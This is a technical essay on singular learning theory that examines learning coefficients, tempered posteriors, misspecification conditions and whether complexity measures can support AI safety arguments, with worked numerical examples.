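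Shirodkar also compared the sampler's estimates with half the sum of h/(h + γ) over an approximate list of curvatures h. This calculation uses nearly the same formula as the tether's and takes much less compute. Across networks trained with seven optimizers, its rank correlation with the sampled estimates was 0.82 for the feed-forward blocks and 0.79 for the attention blocks. Seven optimizers are few, but the result suggests that in practice the sampled estimates may largely reflect how many directions have curvature above a threshold. That count can fail to distinguish directions with quite different exponents.

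### Measuring complexity without a temperature

If β is only part of the measuring device, the same geometry should be measurable without it. Aoyagi's formula does this for deep linear networks, and Shirodkar does it for single directions in trained networks. Shirodkar starts from a direction in which a small change to the weights has no first-order effect on the output, moves the weights a distance t along it, and records how fast the Fisher information grows. If it grows like t^(2(k−1)), the excess loss grows like t^(2k) and the direction's learning coefficient is 1/(2k). For a loss of t⁴, k is 2 and the coefficient is 1/4.

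In linear networks with three, four and five layers, where k should equal the number of layers, the method estimated k as 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. On the transformer, it took 18 seconds, while the calibrated estimate took 453. It uses no posterior, prior or exponent, which supports the claim that λ is a property of the loss geometry and β is a setting in one method of measuring it. But researchers must first find a suitable direction, and Shirodkar can combine the directions into a coefficient for the whole model only in simple cases. Researchers still depend on the tempered posterior and its settings to estimate the overall complexity of a large trained network.

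## Whether learning-coefficient theory survives a wrong model

The learning coefficient λ describes the shape of the expected loss near a minimum, and that shape exists whether or not the model is correct. λ is called a complexity because the free energy contains the term λ log n, which penalizes complicated models. Watanabe proves that the free energy contains this term by assuming a condition that some wrong models violate.

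Write r for the excess log-loss of a parameter w on one observation, meaning the log-loss of w minus that of the KL-optimal distribution, and write E for an average under the truth. On a single observation r can be negative, but E[r] cannot. The condition, relatively finite variance, is that for some constant c > 0

E[r] ≥ c · E[r²]

for every w whose average excess loss is small. So if the predictions of w differ from the optimal ones on individual observations, w must also do worse on average, by an amount in proportion to the squared differences.

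Over n observations, the total excess loss of w has mean n·E[r] and variance at most n·E[r²], so the condition keeps the variance at or below the mean divided by c. If c is 1/8 and the mean is 800, the standard deviation is at most 80, and w will almost never fit the data as well as the optimum by chance. Without the condition, the standard deviation can be much larger than the mean.

### When the condition holds

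When the truth is realizable, the condition E[r] ≥ c E[r²] always holds for some c > 0, where r is the log of the true density divided by p(y | w). Because p(y | w) integrates to 1, e^(−r) averages to 1 under the truth. For small r, e^(−r) is about 1 − r + r²/2, so E[r] is about half of E[r²], and c can be close to 1/2 near the optimum.

It also holds for a wrong model that is regular, because E[r] and E[r²] then both grow with the square of the distance from the optimum. If the model is N(w, 1) and the truth is N(0, 4), E[r] is w²/2 and E[r²] is 4w² + w⁴/4. The ratio E[r]/E[r²] is then 1/(8 + w²/2), or about 1/8 near w = 0.

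Neither argument covers a model that is both wrong and singular, and Watanabe notes that the condition does not hold in general for such models. "Regular" also has a slightly different meaning when the model is wrong. It requires a single optimal parameter, where the expected loss has positive definite curvature. This curvature equals the Fisher information only if the model is correct, so a model with positive definite Fisher information can still be singular relative to a particular true distribution.

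A network's loss can be flat in some direction for two reasons. Changing the weights may leave the function unchanged, as when a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero. Then r is 0 on every observation and the condition holds. Or the function may change, with a better fit on some inputs cancelling a worse fit on others. Then E[r²] grows while E[r] barely does, and the condition fails. A correct model rules out such cancellation, because any change to the optimal distribution moves it away from the true distribution.

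### The same inequality in Grünwald's work

Learning theorists call this inequality the Bernstein condition. Van Erven and colleagues state it as E[r²] ≤ B·(E[r])^b, for some constant B and some b between 0 and 1. With b = 1 and B = 1/c, this is relatively finite variance, except that it applies to every w, not only those near the optimum. For bounded losses, b determines how fast the excess loss can shrink, from 1/√n at b = 0 to 1/n at b = 1.

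Van Erven and colleagues prove that for bounded losses the Bernstein condition with b = 1 is equivalent to the central condition at some positive exponent, the requirement behind Grünwald's repair of the posterior. One direction is easy to derive. For any x up to 1.79, e^x is at most 1 + x + x². Suppose r always lies between −V and V, and let η be at most 1.79/V. Setting x = −ηr and averaging gives

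E[e^(−ηr)] ≤ 1 − η·E[r] + η²·E[r²] ≤ 1 − η·E[r]·(1 − η/c)

where the second step uses relatively finite variance. The right-hand side is at most 1 if η ≤ c. Every exponent up to the smaller of c and 1.79/V is therefore safe, in the sense that it satisfies the central condition. If a classifier never gives any label a probability below 0.01, for example, V is at most 4.6 and 1.79/V is at least 0.39.

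Conversely, a safe exponent η implies relatively finite variance, by a similar argument that uses a lower bound on e^x. The constant is c = (e^(−ηV) − 1 + ηV)/(ηV²), which is 0.09 for η = 1/4 and V = 4.

These bounds are conservative. Close to the optimum, E[e^(−ηr)] is about 1 − η·E[r] + η²·E[r²]/2, so the largest safe exponent there is twice the ratio of E[r] to E[r²]. With a correct model this is 2 × 1/2 = 1. In the normal example it is 2 × 1/8 = 1/4, the critical exponent found earlier. Van Erven and colleagues find that the same limit, 1 divided by the variance, also works for any true distribution whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance.

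For bounded losses, some fixed exponent can repair any wrong model that satisfies Watanabe's condition, at least in large samples. With unbounded losses, either of the two conditions can hold without the other. Van Erven and colleagues show that the Bernstein condition fails for the model N(w, 1), even when the model is correct, if w can be any real number. Very bad values of w make E[r²] enormous, even though they are easy to distinguish from good ones. Watanabe avoids this by restricting the parameters to a bounded set. Conversely, if the true distribution has power-law tails, the average of e^(−ηr) can be infinite for every η > 0 while the Bernstein condition holds. Watanabe's theory may then apply even though no exponent is safe.

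### A fair coin and two wrong biases

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, with equal prior probability. Both have an expected log-loss of 0.714 per toss, compared with 0.693 for the true probability of 0.5. On each toss, the difference r between their log-losses is 0.405 or −0.405, with equal probability. So E[r] is 0 and E[r²] is 0.164, and no positive c satisfies the condition E[r] ≥ c E[r²].

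No positive exponent η satisfies the central condition either. The likelihood ratio raised to η averages (1.5^η + 1.5^(−η))/2, which exceeds the condition's limit of 1 for every η > 0. The average is 1.083 at η = 1 and 1.0008 at η = 0.1.

The posterior log odds are 0.405 times the excess of heads over tails, so they follow a random walk with standard deviation 0.405√n, which is about 40 after 10,000 tosses. In more than half of samples of that size, the ordinary posterior gives odds of over 10¹¹ to 1 in favour of a hypothesis that is no better than its rival. Setting β = 1/log n reduces the standard deviation to about 4 and the median odds to about 20 to 1. But the standard deviation still grows with n, and reaches 29 after a million tosses. The exponent β would have to shrink like 1/√n to stop this growth.

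Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. If the true probability of heads, θ, is slightly above 1/2, then 0.6 is the better hypothesis and the largest safe exponent is log(θ/(1 − θ))/log 1.5.

| True heads probability | Largest safe exponent | Tosses before the average lead of 0.6 exceeds the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | about 25 |
| 0.51 | 0.099 | 2,500 |
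| 0.501 | 0.0099 | 250,000 |
| 0.5 | none | never |

When θ = 0.501, the condition holds and the large-sample theory is correct. But the theory is of little use for describing the posterior after 10,000 tosses, which is nearly as erratic as it would be for a fair coin.

### More than one optimal distribution

Van Erven and colleagues prove that the central condition can hold only if the KL-optimal distribution is unique. If two different distributions have the same expected log-loss, an equal mixture of them has a lower one, so the misspecification is bad in Grünwald and van Ommen's sense. In the coin example, the mixture is the fair coin. The result is about distributions, so many settings of a network's weights can give the same function without violating uniqueness.

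Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, work out what happens to the free energy. With L₀ as the expected log-loss of the optimal distributions, the average free energy is about

nL₀ − μ√n + λ log n

The new term arises because one of the optimal distributions always fits the sample better by chance, and the posterior concentrates on it. With two optimal distributions, μ is s/√(2π), where s is the standard deviation of the difference between their log-losses on one observation.

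For the coin, μ is 0.162, so the new term is −16 after 10,000 tosses. The true λ is 0, because both hypotheses are optimal and there is nothing to specify more precisely. An analyst who estimated λ by subtracting nL₀ from the average free energy and dividing by log n would get −1.7 after 10,000 tosses and −12 after a million.

Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the formula on a regression with one sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises or falls once. The true function rises, stays level and then falls, so the sigmoid can match the rise or the fall but not both, and the two fits are equally good. In simulations with 100 to 600 observations, the average free energy differed from the formula by a roughly constant amount. By my calculation from their settings, μ is about 1.8, which makes the new term about −43 at 600 observations, compared with 6.4 for λ log n.

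They do not settle whether WBIC, the average loss at β = 1/log n, still estimates the free energy in such cases. It does for the coin, where after 10,000 tosses the free energy is on average 15.5 below nL₀ and WBIC is 15.0 below. But λ log n is no longer the main correction to nL₀ in that free energy.

The average log-loss on new data is also lower than that of the best single distribution, by μ/(2√n). In the coin example, this happens because heads and tails are sometimes nearly balanced, so the posterior gives both hypotheses substantial weight and its forecast is close to the correct 50%. The same mixing causes hypercompression, but here it becomes rarer as n grows.

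### A single optimum with too little pull

The condition can fail even when the optimal distribution is unique. Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, which first appeared in 2010, gives an example with two measurements, x and y. In truth they are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The model has the right variances, but its means must lie on the curve

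(a, √(1 − a² + a⁴))

The squared distance from a point on this curve to the true means (0, 0) is 1 + a⁴, so the best parameter is a = 0 and the average excess loss, E[r], is a⁴/2. Near a = 0 the curve almost follows a circle around the truth, so moving along it changes the predictions much more than it worsens them. E[r²] is about a², so the ratio of E[r] to E[r²] is about a²/2, which goes to zero as a does.

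Watanabe calls a problem renormalizable if the average excess loss is at least a fixed positive multiple of the KL divergence of w from the optimal distribution. This condition is close to relatively finite variance, but it measures the difference between distributions under the optimal distribution instead of the true one. In this example the divergence is about a²/2, so the problem is non-renormalizable.

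Suppose that in 10,000 observations the sample mean of x is 0.01, a typical error, and the sample mean of y is 0. In a regular model, an error of this size would move the estimate by about 0.01. Here the best-fitting a satisfies 2a³ = 0.01, so a is about 0.17. At that value, the total log-loss on the sample is 12.8 lower than that of the optimal distribution. Since λ is 1/4 for a loss of a⁴/2, λ log n is only 2.3.

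Watanabe shows that the expected excess loss shrinks like n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. The large-sample formula that Ng and colleagues cite for a network's log-loss also depends on the condition, so it fails here too. The functional variance is the sum over observations of the posterior variance of each one's log-loss. It grows like n^(1/3) instead of leveling off, and a researcher could look for this growth as a warning sign. A relation that estimates the loss on new data from the training loss and the functional variance still holds.

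Sampling noise also distorts the estimate of λ. For the sample just described, with a flat prior and no tether, Lau and colleagues' estimator gives about 0.57 at the standard β = 1/log n, although the volume exponent is still 1/4. The sample has moved the minimum to where the loss is approximately quadratic, and as n grows the estimate usually tends to 1/2. At β = 0.001 the estimate is 0.26, because the posterior then spreads over a region where the a⁴ shape outweighs the sampling noise.

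### Trained networks

The local learning coefficient, defined as a volume exponent, depends only on the expected loss and does not need relatively finite variance. Lau and colleagues do need this condition to derive the local free energy formula, so they assume it, along with a unique optimal distribution. Their deep linear networks satisfy it automatically because networks of the same kind generated the data. They say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for experiments on real data, and that such assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for many of the theory's results.

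Restricting the analysis to a small ball around one minimum avoids ties between distant minima, but it also makes wrong models more common. If a trained network is at a local minimum that is not global, no network in the ball around it reproduces the truth, so the model restricted to that ball is wrong even if the full architecture could represent the truth exactly. This matters for measurements made partway through training.

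Ties matter again when researchers use λ to explain why a posterior puts more mass on one solution than another. Two networks can have the same average loss but different losses on individual examples. If the difference between their log-losses has a standard deviation of 0.3 per example, the difference between their total losses over 50,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 67. Since log 50,000 is 10.8, that is about as large as the effect of a difference of 6 in λ. Which network gets more posterior mass could therefore depend as much on the sample as on the networks' complexity.

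Relatively finite variance limits this noise. For example, a simpler solution might have a λ that is 10 lower than the optimal solution's. With a million observations, its lower complexity exactly offsets its worse fit when its total excess loss is 10 log n, or about 138. If c is 1/4, the standard deviation of that excess loss is then at most about 24. As n grows, this bound grows only like √(log n), while the complexity difference grows like log n, so complexity eventually outweighs the noise.

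### An extension to reinforcement learning

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to agents that learn from rewards. Their loss is regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the expected return of the agent's policy. They estimate it from recorded trajectories, weighting each by the ratio of its probability under the policy being evaluated to its probability under the policy that produced it. The prior times the exponential of minus n times this estimate is a generalized posterior, and they cite Bissiri and colleagues' coherence argument to justify it.

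They need their own version of relatively finite variance. They prove that it holds at every global minimum if no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This is true in a deterministic environment if the model contains an optimal policy. An optimal policy then has zero regret on every trajectory, so there is no noise at the optimum. The condition on returns can fail when transitions are random. For example, if the best first action gives the agent an equal chance of earning 2 or 0, the best expected return is 1, but some trajectories earn 2.

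Elliott and colleagues trained agents to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, with the cheese often in the top-left corner. Many agents first moved up or left at random. They then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the estimated local learning coefficient averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these three stages.

The first two stages are not global minima, so the proof does not guarantee the variance condition there, and Elliott and colleagues say that the condition must be verified. They add that the free energy formula does not need the condition if it uses the expected regret instead of its estimate, and that their estimator targets this version. The rising estimates are therefore evidence that the policies became more complex in the geometric sense. Explaining the stages by a posterior that trades regret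 against complexity requires both the variance condition and a link between that posterior and gradient-based training. They describe that link as an open problem.

### Finite samples and the exponent 1

Even when relatively finite variance holds, it guarantees only asymptotic behavior. Each of Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions with finitely many covariates is regular, so it satisfies the condition if the parameters are bounded and the noise variance stays above some positive limit. For the coefficients, c is about 1/4 near the optimum, which matches the critical exponent of 1/2 at a fixed noise variance. Because λ log n grows without limit, the free energy must then eventually stay above the total log-loss of the KL-optimal distribution, which rules out further hypercompression.

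The failure can still last long enough to matter. With λ = 3, the formula predicts that the Bayesian forecasts will be behind by about 13.5 after 90 observations. In the run that Grünwald and van Ommen examined, they were ahead by more than 30. The formula omits terms that stay bounded as n grows, but with up to 50 covariates and 90 observations, those terms were larger than λ log n. A neural network can have more parameters than observations, so we have no reason to assume that the omitted terms are small. Grünwald and Langford's example, where the failure is permanent, has infinitely many classifiers and is outside the theory's scope.

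The choice β = 1/log n offers some protection because it eventually falls below any fixed safe exponent. This takes 55 observations if exponents up to 1/4 are safe, about 22,000 if the limit is 0.1, and about 485 million if it is 0.05.

However, WBIC uses this β to estimate the free energy at exponent 1, where hypercompression occurs. If WBIC were accurate on the regression data, it would select needlessly large regressions, as the free energy does. If the lower exponent prevented this, WBIC might select better regressions, but it would no longer estimate the free energy accurately.

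## Whether tempering makes complexity claims about networks more defensible

An argument about AI safety that calls a network simple because of its learning coefficient may rest on any of these claims:

- The measurement claim: this trained network has a learning coefficient of about λ.
- The posterior claim: among solutions that fit the data about equally well, a Bayesian posterior favours those with low λ.
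- The training claim: gradient descent favours them too.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains why it matters which solution training finds. Two networks can fit the same training data by different mechanisms and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and testing on more data of the same kind won't reveal the difference. In one well-known case, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, it became clear that the agent had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin.

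Predicting from λ which mechanism an agent will learn requires the training claim, which Levine treats as an open problem. Levine adds that the theory does not guarantee that the selected mechanism is the intended one.

Developmental interpretability, which Levine also describes, requires only the measurement claim. It tracks the estimated local learning coefficient during training and looks for jumps when new internal structure forms. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents the theory as a way to relate training data to structures inside a model, for use in interpretability and alignment. Anyone who wants to shape those structures by choosing the data also needs to know what training favours.

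### Whether a low λ means a simple function

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. How a learning method generalizes depends on its prior and on which function each parameter setting produces, and Skalse argues that the theory abstracts away from both. A low λ means that many nearby parameters predict almost equally well, but the function they compute may be simple in one architecture and complicated in another.

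Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Skalse argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the solution with the lowest λ is x⁴, although simpler polynomials also fit. The example doesn't quite work because, with enough data to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. The next term in the free energy, which is proportional to log log n, favours the constant 1 over x⁴.

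A one-parameter model, f(x) = (1 + θ³)x⁴, illustrates Skalse's point better. At θ = 0, f is x⁴, and the excess loss nearby grows like θ⁶, so λ is 1/6. At θ = −1, f is zero everywhere, and the excess loss nearby grows like (θ + 1)², so λ is 1/2, which is higher even though the zero function is simpler.

In the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, accepted that such models exist but replied that λ was never meant to measure the complexity of the function itself. It measures how complex it is to represent a distribution with a particular model's parameters. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data.

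Skalse agreed with this division, and also thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. People still disagree about how much the theory contributes. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on the prior and on the map from parameters to functions. He is right, but the general theorems take λ as given and don't show that networks have a low λ on the data people care about. Tempering can't show this either, because it changes neither the architecture nor the shape of the expected loss.

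### A link between λ and program length

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects λ to a notion of complexity based on programs rather than neural networks. The Solomonoff distribution gives each string of bits the probability that a universal computer will print it when fed random bits. A program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so a string is likely if short programs print it. The negative logarithm of a string's probability is a code length for that string.

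Troiani and Murfet construct a program that draws a parameter from a model's prior and prints data from the corresponding distribution. The program locates the parameter more and more precisely as it runs, so that at step t the log-probability of the output is off by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64. The program therefore gives any data set a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's marginal likelihood, and the free-energy formula yields

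code length ≤ n · (average log-loss of the best parameter) + λ log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The remainder includes the length of the program that describes the model, which doesn't depend on the data.

The construction assumes that the model is computable, with bounded parameters, finitely many possible outcomes and no outcome probability close to zero. The formula with λ also requires independent data and Watanabe's conditions, including relatively finite variance. The true distribution need not belong to the model.

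The result gives λ log n a meaning outside Bayesian statistics, as part of the length of a code. But it is only an upper bound, and another program may encode the same data much more briefly. A model like (1 + θ³)x⁴ can therefore still give the simpler function the higher λ, so the result does not answer Skalse's objection.

It also uses the ordinary likelihood, and its code-length interpretation does not carry over to exponents below 1. Probabilities raised to such an exponent can add up to more than 1, as in the earlier coin example, so no program can print outcomes with those probabilities. Someone who uses description length to justify a preference for low λ would need a further argument to justify that preference under a tempered posterior.

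### A fixed exponent leaves λ unchanged

Tempering with a fixed exponent η acts like changing the sample size from n to ηn, so the λ log n term in the free energy becomes λ log(ηn) = λ log n + λ log η. The added term λ log η doesn't depend on n, and λ is unchanged.

Tempering therefore does not strengthen the measurement claim. The practical difficulty with the measurement is sampling, especially near the best parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the samplers for 405 of 630 combinations of settings passed a convergence check on the loss, but they failed at the two highest inverse temperatures, where the samples should concentrate near the best parameters.

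### The exponent can reverse the preference

Suppose that, of two solutions, the first has a lower average loss by ΔL and the second has a lower learning coefficient by Δλ. At exponent η, the better fit gives the first solution an advantage of ηnΔL, and the lower complexity gives the second an advantage of Δλ log(ηn). The posterior favours the solution with the larger advantage, if we ignore the bounded terms and the randomness of the sample.

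With a million observations, ΔL = 0.001 and Δλ = 50, the comparison is:

| Exponent η | Advantage in fit | Advantage in complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 806 | complex |
| 1 | 1,000 | 691 | complex |
| 0.67 | 670 | 671 | nearly tied |
| 0.5 | 500 | 656 | simple |
| 0.072 (1/log n) | 72 | 559 | simple |

The odds are about e³⁰⁹ to 1 for the complex solution at η = 1, and about e¹⁵⁶ to 1 for the simple one at η = 0.5.

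These numbers could describe the agent and the coin. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one training episode out of 1,000, and an agent that always moves right has an extra log-loss of 1 in those episodes. Its average extra log-loss is then 0.001. If an agent that goes to the coin has a λ higher by 50, the ordinary posterior favours the intended behaviour and the posterior at η = 0.5 favours the shortcut, so strengthening the preference for simplicity by lowering η would make this agent less safe.

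At any fixed exponent η, the posterior eventually favours the complex solution as data accumulate, because that solution fits better. In this example, the switch happens once ηn passes about 671,000. That takes about 671,000 observations at η = 1, 1.34 million at η = 0.5, and 11 million at η = 1/log n.

When the two solutions have exactly the same expected loss, a lower λ is an advantage at every fixed positive exponent, given enough data. Levine's statement that the posterior favours the most degenerate solution is about this case when the model contains the truth. Two different functions can also tie in a wrong model, but then relatively finite variance fails and chance differences in fit can outweigh complexity. If the losses differ, a claim that the posterior favours simplicity is incomplete without a stated exponent and a reason for choosing it.

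### What a lower exponent gains

The best reason to choose an exponent below 1 is that the ordinary posterior may favour solutions that are bad individually but predict well as a mixture. A safety argument usually concerns one trained network, so a mixture's good performance does little to support it. If the central condition holds at some positive exponent, tempering can make the posterior concentrate on the KL-optimal distribution, so that the solutions it favours are at least good individually.

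Tempering also makes the comparison less sensitive to sampling noise. Suppose two solutions have the same expected loss, the difference between their log-losses has a standard deviation of 0.3 per observation, and one has a λ that is lower by 10. With a million observations, the chance difference in total loss is typically about 300, while the complexity advantage is only 138. At η = 0.1 these become 30 and 115, so the posterior usually favours the simpler solution. The disadvantage is that it also favours the simpler solution when that solution's expected loss is worse by up to 0.00115 per observation, compared with 0.00014 at η = 1.

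Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a guarantee for tempered posteriors that contains λ and doesn't assume a correct likelihood. Write r for the excess loss of a parameter on one observation. They assume that there are positive constants C and a such that, for every parameter and every s between −a and a,

E[exp(s · (r − E[r]))] ≤ exp(s² · C · E[r] / 2)

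For small s, this limits the variance of r to C times its mean, much as relatively finite variance does. Setting s = −η shows that the central condition holds for every η up to the smaller of 2/C and a. The assumption also requires all optimal parameters to give the same loss on every observation, so it excludes ties between genuinely different solutions.

For any η below that limit, Wang and Yang prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

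average excess loss under the posterior ≤ 2/[(1 − ηC/2) · ηn] · [λ log n + log(2/δ) + constant]

where the constant doesn't depend on n. Watanabe's free-energy formula holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas this bound holds at any sample size.

The permitted exponents can be small. For squared error, with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise with variance 1 and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Wang and Yang's constants give C = 36 and require η < 1/18. The log-loss of a normal model with variance 1 is half the squared error, so the exponent on the likelihood must be below 1/9. At η = 1/36, which minimizes the bound's leading factor, the λ term is 144λ log n/n. With λ = 100 and a million observations, this term is about 0.2, so the bound is far too loose to distinguish solutions whose losses differ by 0.001.

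For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, Wang and Yang bound λ by half the parameter count of a smaller network that computes the true function. If a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output is enough, λ is at most 30.5, however large the trained network is. The result allows the noise to be misspecified, but it assumes that the trained network can represent the true regression function.

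The constant in the bound can also depend heavily on model size. Wang and Yang apply their theorem to matrix completion, where they model a d₁ × d₂ matrix as the product of two matrices with inner dimension H. Part of their constant is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 with H = 10, λ is 582, while half the parameter count is 1,000. With a million observations, λ log n is about 8,000, while H²(d₁ + d₂) is 20,000 before multiplying by the logarithm. The part of the bound that does not involve λ may therefore be larger than the part that does.

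The theorem bounds the average loss under the posterior. It supports the view that a suitably tempered posterior predicts well when λ is low, but it doesn't compare two solutions, so it doesn't establish the posterior claim.

Lowering the exponent also makes the large-sample formula less reliable, because it reduces the effective sample size from n to ηn. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks may already have too little data for the formula, even if they learn by Bayesian updating or a rescaled version of it. One example is the factorization of a trained network's weight matrix into two smaller matrices. The matrix's singular values fall off gradually, so many are small but none is exactly zero. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero to apply the formula gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong rate of growth.

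Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the large-sample formula is valid, and wrote in 2023 that it had worked surprisingly well in small models with relatively few observations. It was not yet known whether the formula works for large language models.

### Who chooses the exponent

If analysts can choose the exponent freely, they can reach whichever conclusion they want. In the example above, the posterior favours the simple solution at η = 0.5 and the more complex one at η = 1. Established criteria don't settle which exponent to use, since SafeBayes considers only exponents up to 1 and many networks predict best above 1. Complexity claims would be more defensible if analysts fixed the rule for choosing η before comparing solutions, or reported the range of η over which their conclusion holds. In the example, the posterior favours the simple solution at every η below about 0.67,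 down to values too small for the formula to apply.

Training has no explicit exponent, but its settings can imply one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats stochastic gradient descent as sampling from a tempered posterior whose temperature, for a given data set, is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the batch size. This approximation requires small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and gradient noise that varies slowly with the parameters.

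If this is right, doubling the batch size doubles the exponent, which is enough to move it from 0.5 to 1 and reverse the preference in the example. Lau and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their image classifiers had lower complexity estimates when trained with larger steps and smaller batches. But engineers choose step and batch sizes mainly for speed, stability and accuracy, not to make the implied exponent suitable for a safety argument.

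Temperature can also affect the prior as well as the likelihood. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the posterior for training with added noise and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At temperature T, the implied noise variance of the data is T/2, and the prior variance of each group of weights is T divided by the strength of its weight decay. Lowering the temperature therefore narrows the prior too, as it does in most experiments with cold posteriors.

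### How closely gradient descent resembles a tempered posterior

Skalse, otherwise a severe critic, does not object to modelling trained networks as Bayesian. Skalse worked with Chris Mingard and colleagues on a 2020 comparison of gradient descent and posterior sampling, and considers the two quite similar in practice. Murfet thinks the gap is probably larger. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize their examples even though a solution that generalizes is available. Skalse replied that the posterior also gives memorizing solutions some weight, so the question is whether training finds them more often than posterior sampling would.

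A posterior and a training run can differ even when the noise is very small. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the length of the run goes to infinity. Gradient descent without noise can stay permanently in the first minimum it reaches. With any noise at all, a long enough run can escape and visit every region in proportion to its posterior weight. Real training uses some noise and a limited number of steps, so it may match neither limit.

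*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives the most direct theoretical support for the training claim. Larsson studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, started where the training loss is zero. The loss w₁²w₂⁴, for example, is zero on the two axes. Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the w₂ axis and 1/4 on the w₁ axis.

On the w₂ axis, the loss barely constrains w₂, but w₁ keeps fluctuating around zero. The valley is narrower where w₂ is larger, so these fluctuations push w₂ towards the centre, with an average force proportional to 1/w₂. Larsson's calculation suggests that in the limit of small steps, the parameters reach the centre, move onto the w₁ axis and stay there. This takes them from a region with λ = 1/2 to one with λ = 1/4, even though the loss is the same in both.

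Larsson shows that a similar pull towards lower λ appears for any analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near every point), but hasn't proved that the training process converges to the limiting motion. The analysis doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose loss isn't analytic, or noise that differs between directions, as noise from random batches does.

The pull also acts only along connected sets of equally good parameters. It can't carry a network across a barrier to a simpler solution elsewhere, and it doesn't explain when training would favor a solution with a lower λ but a higher loss. It can be slow too, because motion along the valley takes on the order of 1/(step size)² steps, or about a million for a step size of 0.001.

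In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) trained many identical small networks on an artificial two-class data set, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared their distribution with a posterior. Training put more weight on one cluster than the posterior did. After a correction for how easily gradient descent can reach each region, the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009. The solutions also tended to have low estimates of λ.

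The close match is weaker support than it seems. Hennick and De Baerdemacker used noisy gradient steps to approximate the posterior, so they compared two related algorithms. They chose the correction's length scale ξ by comparing predicted and observed distributions of trained networks. Their theory also assumes large batches and training that has reached a steady state, and it doesn't fully cover Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts its step sizes.

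Their measurements on larger networks suggest that a steady state can be far away. Under ordinary random motion, the distance the weights travel grows as the square root of time, so it doubles when training lasts four times as long. In a small language model, the distance grew as time to the power 0.33, so four times as much training would multiply it by about 1.6. In ResNet18, the power was 0.004, so the same increase in training would add less than 1% to the distance. The image networks moved so little partly because they were being fine-tuned with small steps, but a process this slow explores very little of the posterior.

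In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory, the temperature is also not the same everywhere. They give it, up to a constant, as

ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

where d describes how quickly training spreads through the available parameters. At their fitted scale of ξ = 0.5, and with d = 20, raising λ from 30 to 40 doubles the temperature. Two solutions with different λ would then have different exponents, and no single value of η could describe which one training favours.
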